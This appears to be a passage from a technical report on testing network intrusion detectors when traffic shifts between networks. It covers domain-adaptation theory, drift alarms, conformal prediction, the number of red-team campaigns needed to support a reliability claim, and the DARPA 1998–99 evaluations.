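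Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved a version of this for training a model. They constructed two rules for labelling the new data that both fit everything the training method has seen but disagree about every new example. A model's error rates under the two rules add up to 100%, so under at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved a matching result for measuring accuracy. Without restrictions on the classifier, its accuracy on new data can be worked out only if the data and the assumptions together determine the probability of each class for any given input.

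The assumption that the method has only flow records is the easiest part of the argument to challenge. Event logs from the computer might show which program made the contacts, and an analyst could ask the administrator by phone. Either would help, but the phone call means labelling 96 flows by hand, and an intruder who uses the administrator's own tools and password can make the logs match too. The argument also concerns the worst case. A detector may work well on a new network, but unlabelled traffic alone cannot justify believing that it does.

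Unlabelled traffic can sometimes show that a detector meets the limit on false alerts. If the limit is 100 false alerts a day and the detector raises only 80 alerts a day on the new network, it meets the limit even if every alert is false. Counting alerts cannot show whether the detector meets the detection limit, because missed attacks raise no alerts.

### Assumptions that escape the argument

An assumption helps if it rules out one of the two networks in advance. One such assumption is that only the mix of flows has changed, so a given flow is as likely to be an attack as it was at headquarters. Another is that only the prevalence of attacks has changed. Garg and colleagues note that either assumption makes it possible to calculate a classifier's accuracy on the new data.

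However, the traffic does not show which assumption is true. Suppose a detector raises 190 alerts a day at headquarters, 90 of them real, and 380 a day on a new network of the same size.

| Network and assumption | Real alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 90 | 100 |
| New network, if attacks are more common but look the same | 280 | 100 |
| New network, if the same kinds of alert are twice as common | 180 | 200 |
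| New network, if a harmless new program causes the extra alerts | 90 | 290 |

The detector meets its false-alert limit in only one of the three cases. Garg and colleagues give a mathematical example of the same problem, in which any method that is right under changed inputs is wrong under changed prevalence.

The assumption that only the inputs have changed is also weaker than it sounds. In an example adapted from the 2010 paper by Ben-David and colleagues, every labelled connection at headquarters is benign and repeats at an interval of an odd number of seconds, while every connection on the new network is malicious and repeats at an even interval. No interval occurs on both networks, so none is benign on one and malicious on the other, and the assumption technically holds. The two sets of traffic are also almost indistinguishable to a simple model, yet that model would misclassify nearly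 every new flow. The assumption therefore helps only with traffic that the labelled data already cover.

### The domain-adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, set an upper limit on how badly a model can do in a new domain. In their terms, the source is where the labels come from and the target is where the model will run:

target error ≤ source error + ½ × distance between the domains + λ

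Each error is the share of all decisions that are wrong. The distance depends on the family of models from which the developers choose. Any two models in the family disagree on some share of the source traffic and some share of the target traffic. The distance is twice the largest difference between these two shares across all pairs of models in the family.

Developers can estimate the distance without attack labels by marking each flow with the network it came from and training a classifier to tell the two networks apart. The type of classifier depends on the model family. If the best such classifier misplaces 45% of the flows from each network, half the distance is 1 − (0.45 + 0.45), or 0.1. If it separates them perfectly, half the distance is 1 and the bound is useless.

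The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single model in the family can achieve on both networks. It is large when similar traffic needs different labels on the two networks. Nobody can calculate it without target labels, because it includes an error rate on the target. Developers usually assume it is small. The 2010 paper showed that a guarantee needs both a small distance and a small λ, and that assuming only the inputs differ between the networks cannot replace either condition.

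This bound can be informative where the classes are of similar size, as in the paper's experiments on whether a product review is favourable, but it is almost uninformative about rare attacks. Suppose that the source error and λ are each 0.001% and half the distance is 2%. The bound then limits the target error to about 2%, or 200,000 of the example network's 10 million daily flows. Within that limit, the detector could miss all 100 malicious flows and raise almost 200,000 false alerts. Even with a total error of 0.001%, it could miss every attack. To guarantee from total error alone that a detector catches 90% of malicious flows, the bound would have to be as low as one in a million.

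Sampling error alone rules that out. The full theorem adds an allowance for error in estimating the distance from a finite sample. For a fairly simple family of models, with a VC dimension (a measure of flexibility) of 50, and 10 million flows from each network, the allowance at 95% confidence is about five percentage points, roughly 5,000 times the prevalence of attacks.

A separate bound on missed attacks would not be dominated by benign traffic. But computing it would mean comparing malicious flows at headquarters with those on the new network, and identifying malicious flows on the new network requires labels.

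### Reweighting old test results

Reweighting reuses labelled flows from headquarters but counts each one according to how common its type is on the new network. As *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains, the weight is the ratio of the two frequencies:

weight = frequency on the new network / frequency at headquarters

In the earlier example of a unit that deploys, harmless reconnection attempts grew from 0.1% of flows to 20%, which gives them a weight of 200. Reweighting would have predicted the rise from 100 to 20,000 false alerts a day, a useful warning before deployment. The prediction is correct if the mix of inputs to the detector has changed but any given input is still as likely to be an attack as before.

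Large weights make the estimate unreliable. Suppose the labelled data contain 50 attacks. One travelled over a slow link like those in the field and has a weight of 200, and the other 49 each have a weight of 0.8. That one attack has about 84% of the total weight, so the estimated detection rate depends mostly on whether the detector catches it. Traffic that never occurred at headquarters is a worse problem, because there are no labelled flows to reweight. A sensor fault can also look like a change in the traffic, and *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* addresses cases where both happen together.

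Developers can use the same weights to retrain a model. The 2010 paper by Ben-David and colleagues gives two examples that a developer could not tell apart. Reweighting cuts the error on the new data from 100% to almost zero in one example and raises it from zero to almost 100% in the other.

Adjusting a model for changed prevalence has a different drawback, because it can lower recall. In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), adapting classifiers to very different class shares raised their accuracy and average precision but substantially lowered their average recall. The adapted classifiers raised fewer false alarms about rare classes but missed more examples of them. An intrusion detector adjusted this way could have higher accuracy while catching fewer attacks.

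### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Developers can also estimate a model's accuracy from its confidence scores, using a method Garg and colleagues developed called average thresholded confidence (ATC). They first measure the model's error on labelled data. If the error is 5%, they find the confidence level below which 5% of those cases fall, say 0.8. They then calculate what share of unlabelled cases from the new setting falls below 0.8. If 12% do, the estimated accuracy is 88%.

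ATC estimated accuracy two to four times as precisely as earlier methods on a range of image and language datasets. It assumes that the relationship between confidence and correctness stays the same. Alalawi's tests on unfamiliar attacks showed that this assumption can fail badly when a classifier confidently calls attacks benign. ATC would give the same estimate for networks A and B because the detector's confidence would be the same on both.

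The rarity of attacks is a further obstacle, because a detector that misses all 100 of the day's malicious flows loses only 0.001 percentage points of accuracy. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) tested two label-free methods on radar, and the better one's estimates were mostly off by less than 0.1, or ten percentage points. Such estimates may be good enough to reveal that a radar has started to fail often, but a ten-point error is 10,000 times the accuracy lost by missing every malicious flow on the example network.

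*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes MOVAL, a method that copes comparatively well with changed class prevalence by estimating performance separately for each class. It needs labelled examples from the old setting, tens per class as a rule of thumb, and assumes that the calibration learned from them still holds in the new one. The paper recommends MOVAL for monitoring and for informing deployment decisions, but warns that it cannot ensure safety under arbitrary shift.

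Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues tested confidence estimates on intrusion data in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026). As traffic gradually changed, their system trained new models and decided whether each should replace the one in service. The table shows the gain over never replacing the model, in percentage points of balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of benign flows that raise no alert).

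| Rule for replacing the model | CICIDS2017 | UNSW-NB15 | ToN-IoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always replace | 9.44 | 4.06 | 2.50 |
| Replace if ATC favours the new model | 8.80 | 3.84 | 2.60 |
| Replace if the new model does at least as well on 32 labelled flows | 9.53 | 4.05 | 2.70 |

ATC did almost as well as the check with labels, but so did replacing the model every time, so the test could show little benefit from a good estimate. A stricter rerun, which kept identical flows from being used for more than one purpose, weakened the case for ATC. The experiment also relied heavily on labels, since every new model in the table trained on 4,000 labelled flows of current traffic. Half of all the flows were attacks, so even the 32-flow check needed 16 labelled attacks.

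### Making two networks look alike

Domain-adversarial training tries to remove the differences between networks before the detector makes a decision. Layeghy, Baktashmotlagh and Portmann (2022), in *DI-NIDS*, applied it to flow records with three connected neural networks:

- A feature extractor condenses the 43 measurements in each flow record into ten numbers.
- A label classifier uses those ten numbers to separate attacks from benign flows, and learns from the labelled source data.
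- A domain classifier uses the same ten numbers to guess which network a flow came from, and learns from both networks' traffic.

Training improves both classifiers but reverses the domain classifier's correction signal before it reaches the extractor. The extractor therefore learns features that help identify attacks and make the two networks hard to tell apart. Layeghy and colleagues then trained a one-class support vector machine, a type of anomaly detector, on these features.

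They trained the system on one public dataset and tested it on another from a different network. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Model | Trained on CIC-2018, tested on UNSW-NB15 | Trained on UNSW-NB15, tested on CIC-2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.84% | 7.70% |
| Anomaly detector alone | 86.15% | 15.74% |
| Domain-adversarial network alone | 17.31% | 61.94% |
| Both combined (DI-NIDS) | 85.79% | 93.29% |

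The combined system was the only one to do well in both directions, a large improvement over the random forest. But in one direction the plain anomaly detector did slightly better, so adaptation added nothing there. Without labels from the new network, a defender could not have known whether adaptation was helping.

The test sets also had a far higher share of attacks than a real network, about 4% of flows in UNSW-NB15 and 12% in CIC-2018. If precision and detection rate both equalled the reported F1 of 85.79%, the false-alarm rate would be about 0.6%. That would mean about 59,000 false alerts a day on the example network.

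Alignment assumes that flows which look alike after the transformation belong to the same class. This can be false when attacks are more common in one network than in the other. If 12% of the training flows are attacks and only 0.001% of the new network's flows are, matching the two overall distributions perfectly would place about 12% of the new network's flows among the training attacks, and nearly all of those flows would be benign.

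Other alignment methods make similar assumptions. *Intrusion Detection in Heterogeneous Networks with Domain-Adaptive Multi-Modal Learning* (Varghese and Taghiyarrenani, 2025) trains a separate input network for each domain and penalises differences between the transformed features. Attacks make up between 15.5% and 79.7% of each dataset, so the results provide little evidence about networks where attacks are rare. *Clustering-Enhanced Domain Adaptation for Cross-Domain Intrusion Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Wang, 2026) groups each network's traffic into clusters and assumes that the most similar clusters correspond. On networks A and B, the script and the implant would fall into the same cluster.

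### Adapting with a few labels

A few labels from the new network show directly which class some of its traffic belongs to, which unlabelled traffic cannot do. *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence for Robust Network Intrusion Detection* (Tran, Sander and colleagues, 2025), which has a co-author at the US Military Academy at West Point, tested how many labels a detector needs. The system reads up to 1,500 bytes of each packet's payload, condenses them into 12 numbers with a neural network and classifies the result with decision trees.

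The model was trained on CIC-IDS-2017 and transferred to data that the Army Cyber Institute recorded in 2023 from a network of connected devices. The best approach kept the first part of the neural network unchanged, retrained the part that groups similar packets, and adjusted the decision trees. With about 16,000 labelled samples from the new data, the model was 98.4% accurate, compared with 98.1% and 96.8% for two conventional neural networks.

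The gain over the better alternative was small, and the labels would be hard to collect in the field. Tran and colleagues balanced the data by discarding 95% of the benign packets, so about 8,000 of the 16,000 samples came from attacks. A method that reads payloads would also get much less information from encrypted links.

In *Generative Active Adaptation for Drifting and Imbalanced Network Intrusion Detection*, Gupta, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the number of labels needed by carefully choosing which flows to label, an approach called active learning. The usual method sends analysts the flows the model is least certain about. Gupta and colleagues found that this misses rare attacks, which models often misclassify with high confidence. Their system, NetGuard, picks flows that are typical of the new traffic and unlike the old. Analysts label those flows, and a generative model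 then creates synthetic examples of the rare attacks for further training.

NetGuard raised a model's overall F1 from 0.60 to 0.86 when the model was moved from the 2017 CIC data to the 2018 data. F1 rose from 0 to 0.71 for password-guessing attacks on file servers and from 0.04 to 0.50 for web attacks. For infiltration, where an intruder works from inside the network, it rose from 0.001 to only 0.30. NetGuard selects flows that look new, which is a sensible way to find new tools. But an intruder who uses tools already on the network produces flows that look like familiar traffic, and NetGuard would be unlikely to select them.

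Scarce labels might also do more good if developers simply trained a new model on them. Chizari, Khan Ali Mirza and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Set Heterogeneous Domain Adaptation for IoT Intrusion Detection*, compared the two options with the same number of labels. They measured how much of the possible improvement adaptation achieved:

share of gap closed = (adapted score − unadapted score) / (fully trained score − unadapted score)

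If an unadapted model scores 0.3, an adapted one 0.75, and one trained with all of the new network's training labels 0.9, adaptation has closed 75% of the gap between the first and the last. With a labelled-target ratio of 1:10, one method closed between 63% and 84% of the gap when it learned from a single source dataset, and another closed between 78% and 93% when it learned from two. In some settings, however, a new model trained only on the same target labels did better than the adapted one. The study also assumed that both networks faced the same classes of attack, so it offers no evidence about new classes.

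Theory supports training on both source and target labels. Ben-David and colleagues (2009) analysed training that gives a weight of α to errors on target labels and 1 − α to errors on source labels. The penalty for the difference between the networks is then at most (1 − α) × (½ × distance + λ), which shrinks as developers give target labels more weight. But relying on a handful of target labels increases the random error, so the best weight depends on how many target labels are available.

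A small labelled sample can also improve estimates of a detector's performance instead of its training. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends the method for combining audits with model predictions so that it can estimate detection and false-alarm rates when inputs have changed, although the sample must still contain some attacks.

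### Drift alarms

A drift alarm compares recent traffic with an earlier reference period and alerts operators if the difference passes a threshold. Many of these alarms use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which Steier and colleagues recommended. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues set their threshold so that about 5% of periods without drift would exceed it, and their alarm fired only after three exceedances in a row.

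On a large network, the standard form of the test is too sensitive to harmless change. With two samples of 10 million flows, any gap between the cumulative distributions above about 0.0006 is significant at the 5% level. A software update that makes 1% of benign flows slightly longer could produce a gap many times larger without changing any of the detector's decisions.

The same test can miss attacks. The example network's 100 malicious flows make up 0.00001 of its traffic, so they can shift the cumulative distribution by at most 0.00001, which is a sixtieth of the gap needed to trigger the alarm. This is true even if the flows are unlike anything the network has carried before.

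| Change on the network | Alarm | Effect on the detector |
|---|---|---|
| An update makes many benign flows longer, but their scores stay low | Fires | None |
| Reconnection attempts rise from 0.1% to 20% of flows | Fires | False alerts rise from 100 to 20,000 a day |
| An intruder takes over 20 of the 200 daily help-desk sessions | Silent | The detector misses the intruder |
| An intruder's new tool produces 100 unusual flows | Silent | The detector may miss all of them |

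Testing each machine separately makes the alarm more sensitive to small changes. If a machine normally has 500 flows a day, an implant that adds 96 could open a gap of up to 0.16, twice the gap needed to trigger the alarm. But the alarm would also fire when an administrator installed the maintenance script. If each of 20,000 machines had a 5% daily chance of a false alarm, there would be about 1,000 false alarms a day.

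Alarms that track a model's errors instead of its traffic avoid some of these problems, but they require labels. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues tested one called ADWIN with labels for eight of every 128 flows. It reacted so rarely that it gained only 0.71 points on CICIDS2017 and nothing on the other two datasets. Always replacing the model after an ordinary drift alarm had gained 9.44 points on CICIDS2017 and 4.06 and 2.50 on the others.

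An alarm also does not show that retraining will help. When the researchers triggered retraining at random on traffic that had not changed, new models trained on 512 flows per class lowered balanced accuracy by 0.24 to 1.70 points. With 2,000 flows per class, the number used to train the original model, balanced accuracy did not fall on average. In 13 replays of real traffic in its original order, always replacing the model never did worse than keeping the old one. Retraining after a false alarm therefore need not do harm if the new model has enough data.

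### Letting the detector abstain

A detector could pass low-confidence flows to an analyst instead of classifying them itself, but this helps only if its confidence is low on the flows it would misclassify. Tran and colleagues trained a second model to predict when their classifier was wrong. On the Army data, with a threshold that flagged 5% of the classifier's correct decisions, the second model caught 59% of its errors.

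They also withheld one type of attack from training to see whether high uncertainty would expose it. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar samples, their best method caught 59% of the withheld attacks on the Army data. On CIC-IDS-2017, the same method caught 15%, less than the 21% caught by a simple confidence score. Flagging 5% of flows on the example network would send analysts about 500,000 a day, 5,000 times its allowance of false alerts.

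Conformal prediction offers a more formal way to abstain. For each flow, the detector returns a set of plausible labels, which may be "benign", "malicious" or both, and an analyst decides the cases where it returns both. Developers first compute a score for how poorly the true label fits each of n labelled flows, such as one minus the probability that the model gave it. To be right with probability 1 − α, they sort these scores from lowest to highest and take as a threshold the one at position

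(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 999 labelled flows and a target of 99%, the threshold is the 990th lowest score. For a new flow, the detector outputs the set of labels that score no higher than this threshold. If the new flow comes from the same distribution as the labelled ones, the set contains the true label at least 99% of the time, regardless of how good the model is.

That guarantee is an average over all traffic. On the example network, prediction sets containing only "benign" would include the true label 99.999% of the time and miss every attack. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on images and on recognising human actions, which found that good average coverage can hide severe failures for particular classes.

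Setting a separate threshold for each class fixes this when the data have not shifted. With 100 labelled attacks and a target of 90%, the threshold for "malicious" is the 91st score. With fewer than nine attacks, no finite threshold meets the target, so the detector has to include "malicious" among the possible labels for every flow. This satisfies the guarantee, but the detector can no longer rule out an attack for any flow.

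After a shift, the thresholds from the old network may no longer be valid. Han and colleagues proved that unlabelled data cannot correct them in general, using an argument like the one about networks A and B. Two new networks can have the same traffic but need different thresholds, so a method that is safe on both must return unnecessarily large sets on one. A detector using such a method would send analysts flows that it could have classified alone.

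Their remedy is a labelled audit of the new network. By their formula, with a 90% target and 95% confidence, the audit needs at least 42 independent examples of each class to set valid, finite thresholds for both. Benign examples are easy to find, but finding 42 malicious ones by random sampling would mean checking about 4.2 million flows on the example network, and several of the 42 might come from the same campaign and so not be independent. A red team could produce 42 separate attacks much sooner, but the resulting threshold would suit the red team's techniques, and a real intruder's flows might score quite differently.

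## How much testing a reliability claim needs

A red team can supply the labelled attacks that ordinary traffic lacks, but each campaign takes people and time, so testers want to run the fewest that will support a claim. On the example network, the claim is that the detector catches at least 90% of campaigns within 24 hours and raises no more than 100 false alerts a day, each with 95% confidence. A short calculation gives the number of campaigns needed to test the detection rate. It also gives a number of flows for testing the false-alert limit, but that number is badly misleading.

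### Counting campaigns

Suppose a detector catches each campaign with probability p, independently of the others. It then catches all n campaigns in a test with probability pⁿ. If the test allows no misses, 95% confidence requires that a detector at the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing:

pⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(p)

The inequality changes direction because ln(p) is negative. For a limit of 90% the formula gives 28.4, so the test needs 29 campaigns.

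| Detection rate to show | Campaigns needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

A test of 29 campaigns is cheap, but it fails many good detectors. One that catches 95% of campaigns in the long run has only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row. Testers can allow some misses if they run more campaigns. ASTM's *E3291-21* (2022), a guide from the standards body, calls the number of failures allowed r. With r = 1, the chance of passing is the chance of no misses plus the chance of exactly one:

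pⁿ + n(1 − p)pⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

For a limit of 90%, this takes 46 campaigns. A detector at that limit has at most a 5% chance of passing each test in the next table, but better detectors are more likely to pass the larger tests.

| Campaigns | Misses allowed | Chance that a 95% detector passes | Chance that a 97% detector passes | Chance that a 99% detector passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% | 41% | 75% |
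| 46 | 1 | 32% | 60% | 92% |
| 61 | 2 | 41% | 72% | 98% |
| 76 | 3 | 47% | 81% | 99% |

Testers would need about 180 campaigns, with 11 misses allowed, to give a detector with a 95% detection rate an 80% chance of passing. Showing that a detector meets a limit therefore takes far fewer campaigns if it exceeds that limit by a wide margin.

Testers also have to choose the size of the test before it begins. If they plan 29 campaigns, see one miss and then extend the test to 46, the probability that a detector that catches only 90% of campaigns will pass rises from 5% to about 7%. Further extensions would raise it more.

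### Why 43 minutes of traffic is not enough

For false alarms, p becomes the share of benign flows that raise no alarm. The limit for the example network is about one false alarm in 100,000 flows, so p is 0.99999 and, by the formula, the test needs about 300,000 benign flows without an alarm. The network carries that many in 43 minutes.

The formula assumes that each flow is an independent trial, but flows on a real network are not independent. Suppose a nightly backup triggers all of the detector's false alerts, between two and three in the morning. A 43-minute test that starts at a random time has a 93% chance of missing the backup entirely, whether the backup triggers 100 false alerts or 10,000.

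Survey statisticians correct for related observations with the design effect. If a sample of n flows comes in groups of m, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = n / design effect

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation. It is 0 if flows in the same group are no more alike than flows in different groups, and 1 if every flow in a group has the same outcome.

Suppose the example network has 20,000 machines with 500 flows a day each, and two machines that run an unusual program cause all 100 false alerts, 50 each. Grouping flows by machine gives a ρ of about 0.1 and a design effect of about 51, so a sample of 300,000 flows from 600 machines gives about as much information as 5,900 independent flows. If testers picked the 600 machines at random, they would have a 94% chance of missing both of the unusual machines. A detector exactly at its limit would therefore pass 94% of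 the time, instead of the 5% expected if flows were independent.

Flows on the same day also share causes, such as a software update or a broken link. If the number of false alerts averages 100 a day with a standard deviation of 100, ρ for days is about 0.00001. Because m is now 10 million, even this small ρ gives a design effect of about 101, so a whole day's traffic gives about as much information as 99,000 independent flows. Recording more days would help far more than doubling the traffic recorded each day, which would raise this number only to about 99,500.

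Testers can avoid estimating ρ by treating the day as the unit. They count the false alerts on each of k days, take the average and the standard deviation s, and calculate

upper limit = average + t × s / √k

For 30 days and 95% confidence, t is about 1.7. If false alerts average 60 with a standard deviation of 80, the upper limit is about 85, and the detector passes. If the standard deviation is 150 instead, the upper limit is about 107, and the detector fails.

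Even 30 days may be too few if they are all alike. Suppose a year has 300 routine days with 50 false alerts each, 53 exercise days with 250 and 12 days of software updates with 400. The yearly average is about 91 a day, just inside the limit, but a month-long test covering only routine days would average 50. If the exercise days produced 400 false alerts each, the detector would exceed its limit, but the routine-day test would still average 50. Testers therefore need several days from each condition the network will face, and they need to weight the results by how common each condition is. The formula above is also too optimistic when a few extreme days dominate the total, which is another reason to sample those conditions deliberately.

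### A test plan for the example network

A plan for the two limits could run as follows.

1. The developers freeze the model, its threshold, its features and its list of muted alerts. The testers write down the pass mark.
2. The testers choose 76 campaigns from a list of adversary behaviour, in proportion to how often they expect the network to face each kind. The campaigns differ in their entry point, tools and targets, and some use techniques that the developers have never seen.
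3. The red team starts campaigns at random times over six months, including nights, exercises and update days. It logs the first malicious flow of each campaign, and the 24-hour clock runs even if a sensor is down.
4. A campaign counts as caught only if an alert identifies one of its flows or machines within 24 hours.
5. Analysts count all other alerts on at least 60 days spread across the network's conditions.
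6. The detector passes if it misses no more than three campaigns and the upper limit on its false alerts is below 100 a day.

The fourth rule matters because a detector that raises 100 false alerts a day will almost always raise one during a campaign. If testers matched alerts to campaigns by time alone, they could credit that detector with catching nearly every campaign. Analysts can skip the investigation in the fifth step if total alerts stay below the limit.

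A 95% confidence level is enough for each of the two parts. A detector that breaks one of the limits has at most a 5% chance of passing the part that tests that limit, and it must pass both parts.

The red team's work is the main expense. If a campaign takes four people a week, 76 campaigns take 304 person-weeks, or between six and seven years for one person. Three such teams could finish in six months. They would also have to keep inventing new tools, because campaigns that reuse a tool are correlated, like flows from one machine. If each tool were used in four campaigns and ρ were 0.2, the design effect would be 1.6 and the test would need 122 campaigns.

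Software can run many more attacks than a human team. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation* (2026) scored automated attackers over 200 simulated episodes each, against a defence of five coordinated AI agents. The main measure was the share of episodes in which the attacker compromised at least one machine. By the arithmetic above, 200 episodes are enough for a demanding test, but runs of one attacking program on one simulated network have a great deal in common, so they are better evidence about that program than about intruders in general. A sensible compromise would be to automate the routine campaigns and use the human team for those that need judgement.

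Sensors can also be tested in exercises, although these are short. *Accelerating AI Development with Cyber Arenas* (2025) describes a trial of an AI network sensor at Cyber Yankee, a two-week exercise in which National Guard units from New England defend simulated critical infrastructure. Two weeks leave little time for 76 separate campaigns, but the trial exposed a fault that testing on a recorded dataset would not have revealed. The sensor depended on switch ports that copy traffic to it, and it unexpectedly lost its data when network problems left too few of those ports.

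### What a passed test assumes

The test attacks must resemble real ones. Suppose a detector catches 97% of campaigns of the kinds included in the test and none of any other kind. Its overall detection rate stays above 90% only if the other kinds make up less than about 7% of real campaigns. Testing more campaigns of the same kinds would not show whether they do. An intelligence service can estimate the mix from records of past intrusions, but those records omit undetected intrusions.

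The detector must also stay the same during testing, because retraining it, changing a threshold, muting another alert or updating the sensor's software can change its error rates. Freezing everything for a year would keep the evidence consistent, but the detector could not be updated to detect attacks discovered during that year.

Finally, the domain must stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and they knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. For a detector that serves a headquarters, a depot and three brigades, the safe course would be a separate test for each of the five, or 380 campaigns in total. Few armed forces could run that many, so they will be tempted to treat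 similar networks as one. The claim then depends on a judgement that the networks are similar enough, as well as on the test.

### The limits of testing for very high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini wrote about much stricter requirements than a 90% detection rate. Regulators wanted some aircraft systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The argument asks what a tester can conclude after running a program for t₀ hours without a failure. If failures occur at a constant but unknown rate and the tester starts with no opinion about that rate, the chance that the program survives another t hours is

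t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives a probability of one half. So after 1,000 hours without a failure, the tester can give only even odds that the program will run for another 1,000. To give even odds on a billion hours, the tester would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years.

Finding and fixing faults does not remove the need for long testing. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command-and-control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so each later fix improves the program less.

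A red team can test a claimed detection rate of 90%, which is far below the reliability levels that are hard to demonstrate by testing. Requirements for automatic blocking come closer to those levels. Suppose the software must not wrongly disconnect a fire-support network more than once in ten years on average. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 30 years of operation without such a mistake. Thirty networks could provide the evidence in one year, but only if they were alike in every way that affects the software. The international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

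A system may be reliable even if testing has not shown it. Bell's telephone switches, which depend on complex software, reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year for a long time, but their owners learned this from years of using many copies. An armed force may reasonably accept a system with less evidence of reliability if the alternative is worse. Littlewood and Strigini noted that military systems often have looser safety requirements than civil ones because their owners weigh the risk of failure against the risk from the enemy.

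Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, defended their earlier argument, with some changes. They explained that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the available evidence, although readers had credited them with a fixed number. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but as the number of trials grows, doubts about the test itself matter more, such as whether the software that judges each result is correct. A test of a detector against a million automated attacks would have the same problem if the labelling program got one in a thousand wrong.

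### When earlier evidence counts

The calculations for campaigns assume that nothing is known about the detector before each test. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that represents what the tester already believes, and updates it with the results. It also gives the probability that the detector meets its limit, which is what a commander is more likely to ask about.

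One convenient prior for a detection rate is the beta distribution with parameters a and 1. After n more campaigns without a miss,

probability that the detection rate is above 90% = 1 − 0.9^(a + n)

A tester with no prior opinion uses a = 1 and needs 28 campaigns without a miss to reach 95%, almost the same as before. If the detector has caught all 18 comparable campaigns so far, a rises to 19. The tester is about 86% sure before the new test starts and needs only ten more campaigns without a miss. If the earlier campaigns took place on a different network and the tester counts each as half a campaign, the new test needs 19 campaigns without a miss.

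This does reduce the testing needed, and ignoring good evidence would be wasteful, but the prior is hard to justify. "Count each as half" is a guess about how similar two networks are, and Littlewood and Strigini observed that software engineers have no accepted measure of similarity. They also calculated that if all n of a developer's earlier products succeeded and the tester knows nothing else, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a contractor whose last four detectors all met their limits, that probability is five sixths, or 83%, which is useful support for a modest reliability claim but very little for a strict one.

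When a reliability requirement is extreme, a Bayesian result depends almost entirely on the prior. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, a tester who wants to be 50% confident of a million hours without failure, but can test for only a thousand, must be almost that confident before testing starts. An official who reads a Bayesian result should therefore ask to see it recalculated with a more sceptical prior. If the conclusion changes a great deal, it was based mostly on prior opinion rather than test results.

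### What retraining does to old evidence

Retraining produces a new model that the earlier test campaigns did not cover. Littlewood and Strigini discussed a similar case, in which a programmer fixing one fault may introduce another. They saw no limit to the harm a bad fix could do, and thought only a long run without new failures could restore confidence. Retraining is a harder case than most fixes because it can change the score of every flow at once.

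Most organisations could not run a full test after every retraining, which would take 912 campaigns a year if they retrained monthly. Carrying all the old evidence forward instead would mean assuming that retraining never makes a detector worse, but in earlier experiments some new models did worse than the ones they replaced.

Suppose testers were 95% sure that the old model met its limit. They are 80% sure that the new model is at least as good, and if it is worse, they give it a 50% chance of meeting the limit. Their confidence in the new model is then 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50%, or 86%. The 80% figure needs evidence, and the best source would be a record of how past retraining affected the same detector.

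Replaying the recorded campaigns through the new model is an easy way to get some of that record. It would quickly expose a model that no longer detects an old attack, provided that the recordings stayed out of its training data. But if developers reject every new model that does badly on the same 76 recordings, they will gradually select models that do well on those recordings, whether or not they detect new attacks.

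Testing on a few new campaigns after each retraining would help detect a fall in the detection rate. If retraining had cut the rate to 70%, ten new campaigns would have a 97% chance of revealing at least one miss. If it had cut the rate only to 85%, there would be about a 20% chance of seeing no misses. This small test can therefore catch a large drop, and the full test could be repeated perhaps once a year to catch slower decline.

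Test evidence goes out of date even if the model is left unchanged. At the decay rates used earlier, a detector might need retraining within months, about as long as the test plan above takes.

### The DARPA evaluations

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for the first large tests of intrusion detectors, which MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran in 1998 and 1999. The laboratory first planned to attack a real network while recording it, but privacy and security concerns ruled that out, according to FKIE-CAD's *DARPA'98 Intrusion Detection Program*. It instead simulated a small Air Force base called Eyrie, using a handful of computers to imitate hundreds of users and thousands of machines.

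*The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, describes the second round of DARPA's evaluation. Eight research groups received three weeks of training data and then two weeks of unlabelled test data. The two sets contained more than 200 attacks of 58 types, some new and some altered to be stealthy. At ten false alarms a day or fewer, the best system in each category caught an average of 72% of old attacks carried out openly but only 19% of new ones. No system detected any instance of ten attack types.

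The gap in detection between old and new attacks is the most valuable result, and it is large enough to remain convincing despite considerable doubt about the details. Other results rest on very few trials. The comparison included only four new probes, which are attacks that scan for weaknesses. A system that caught all four would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that its detection rate was above about 47%. The scoring was also generous because it excluded attacks that a system was not designed to detect, which a real intruder could still use.

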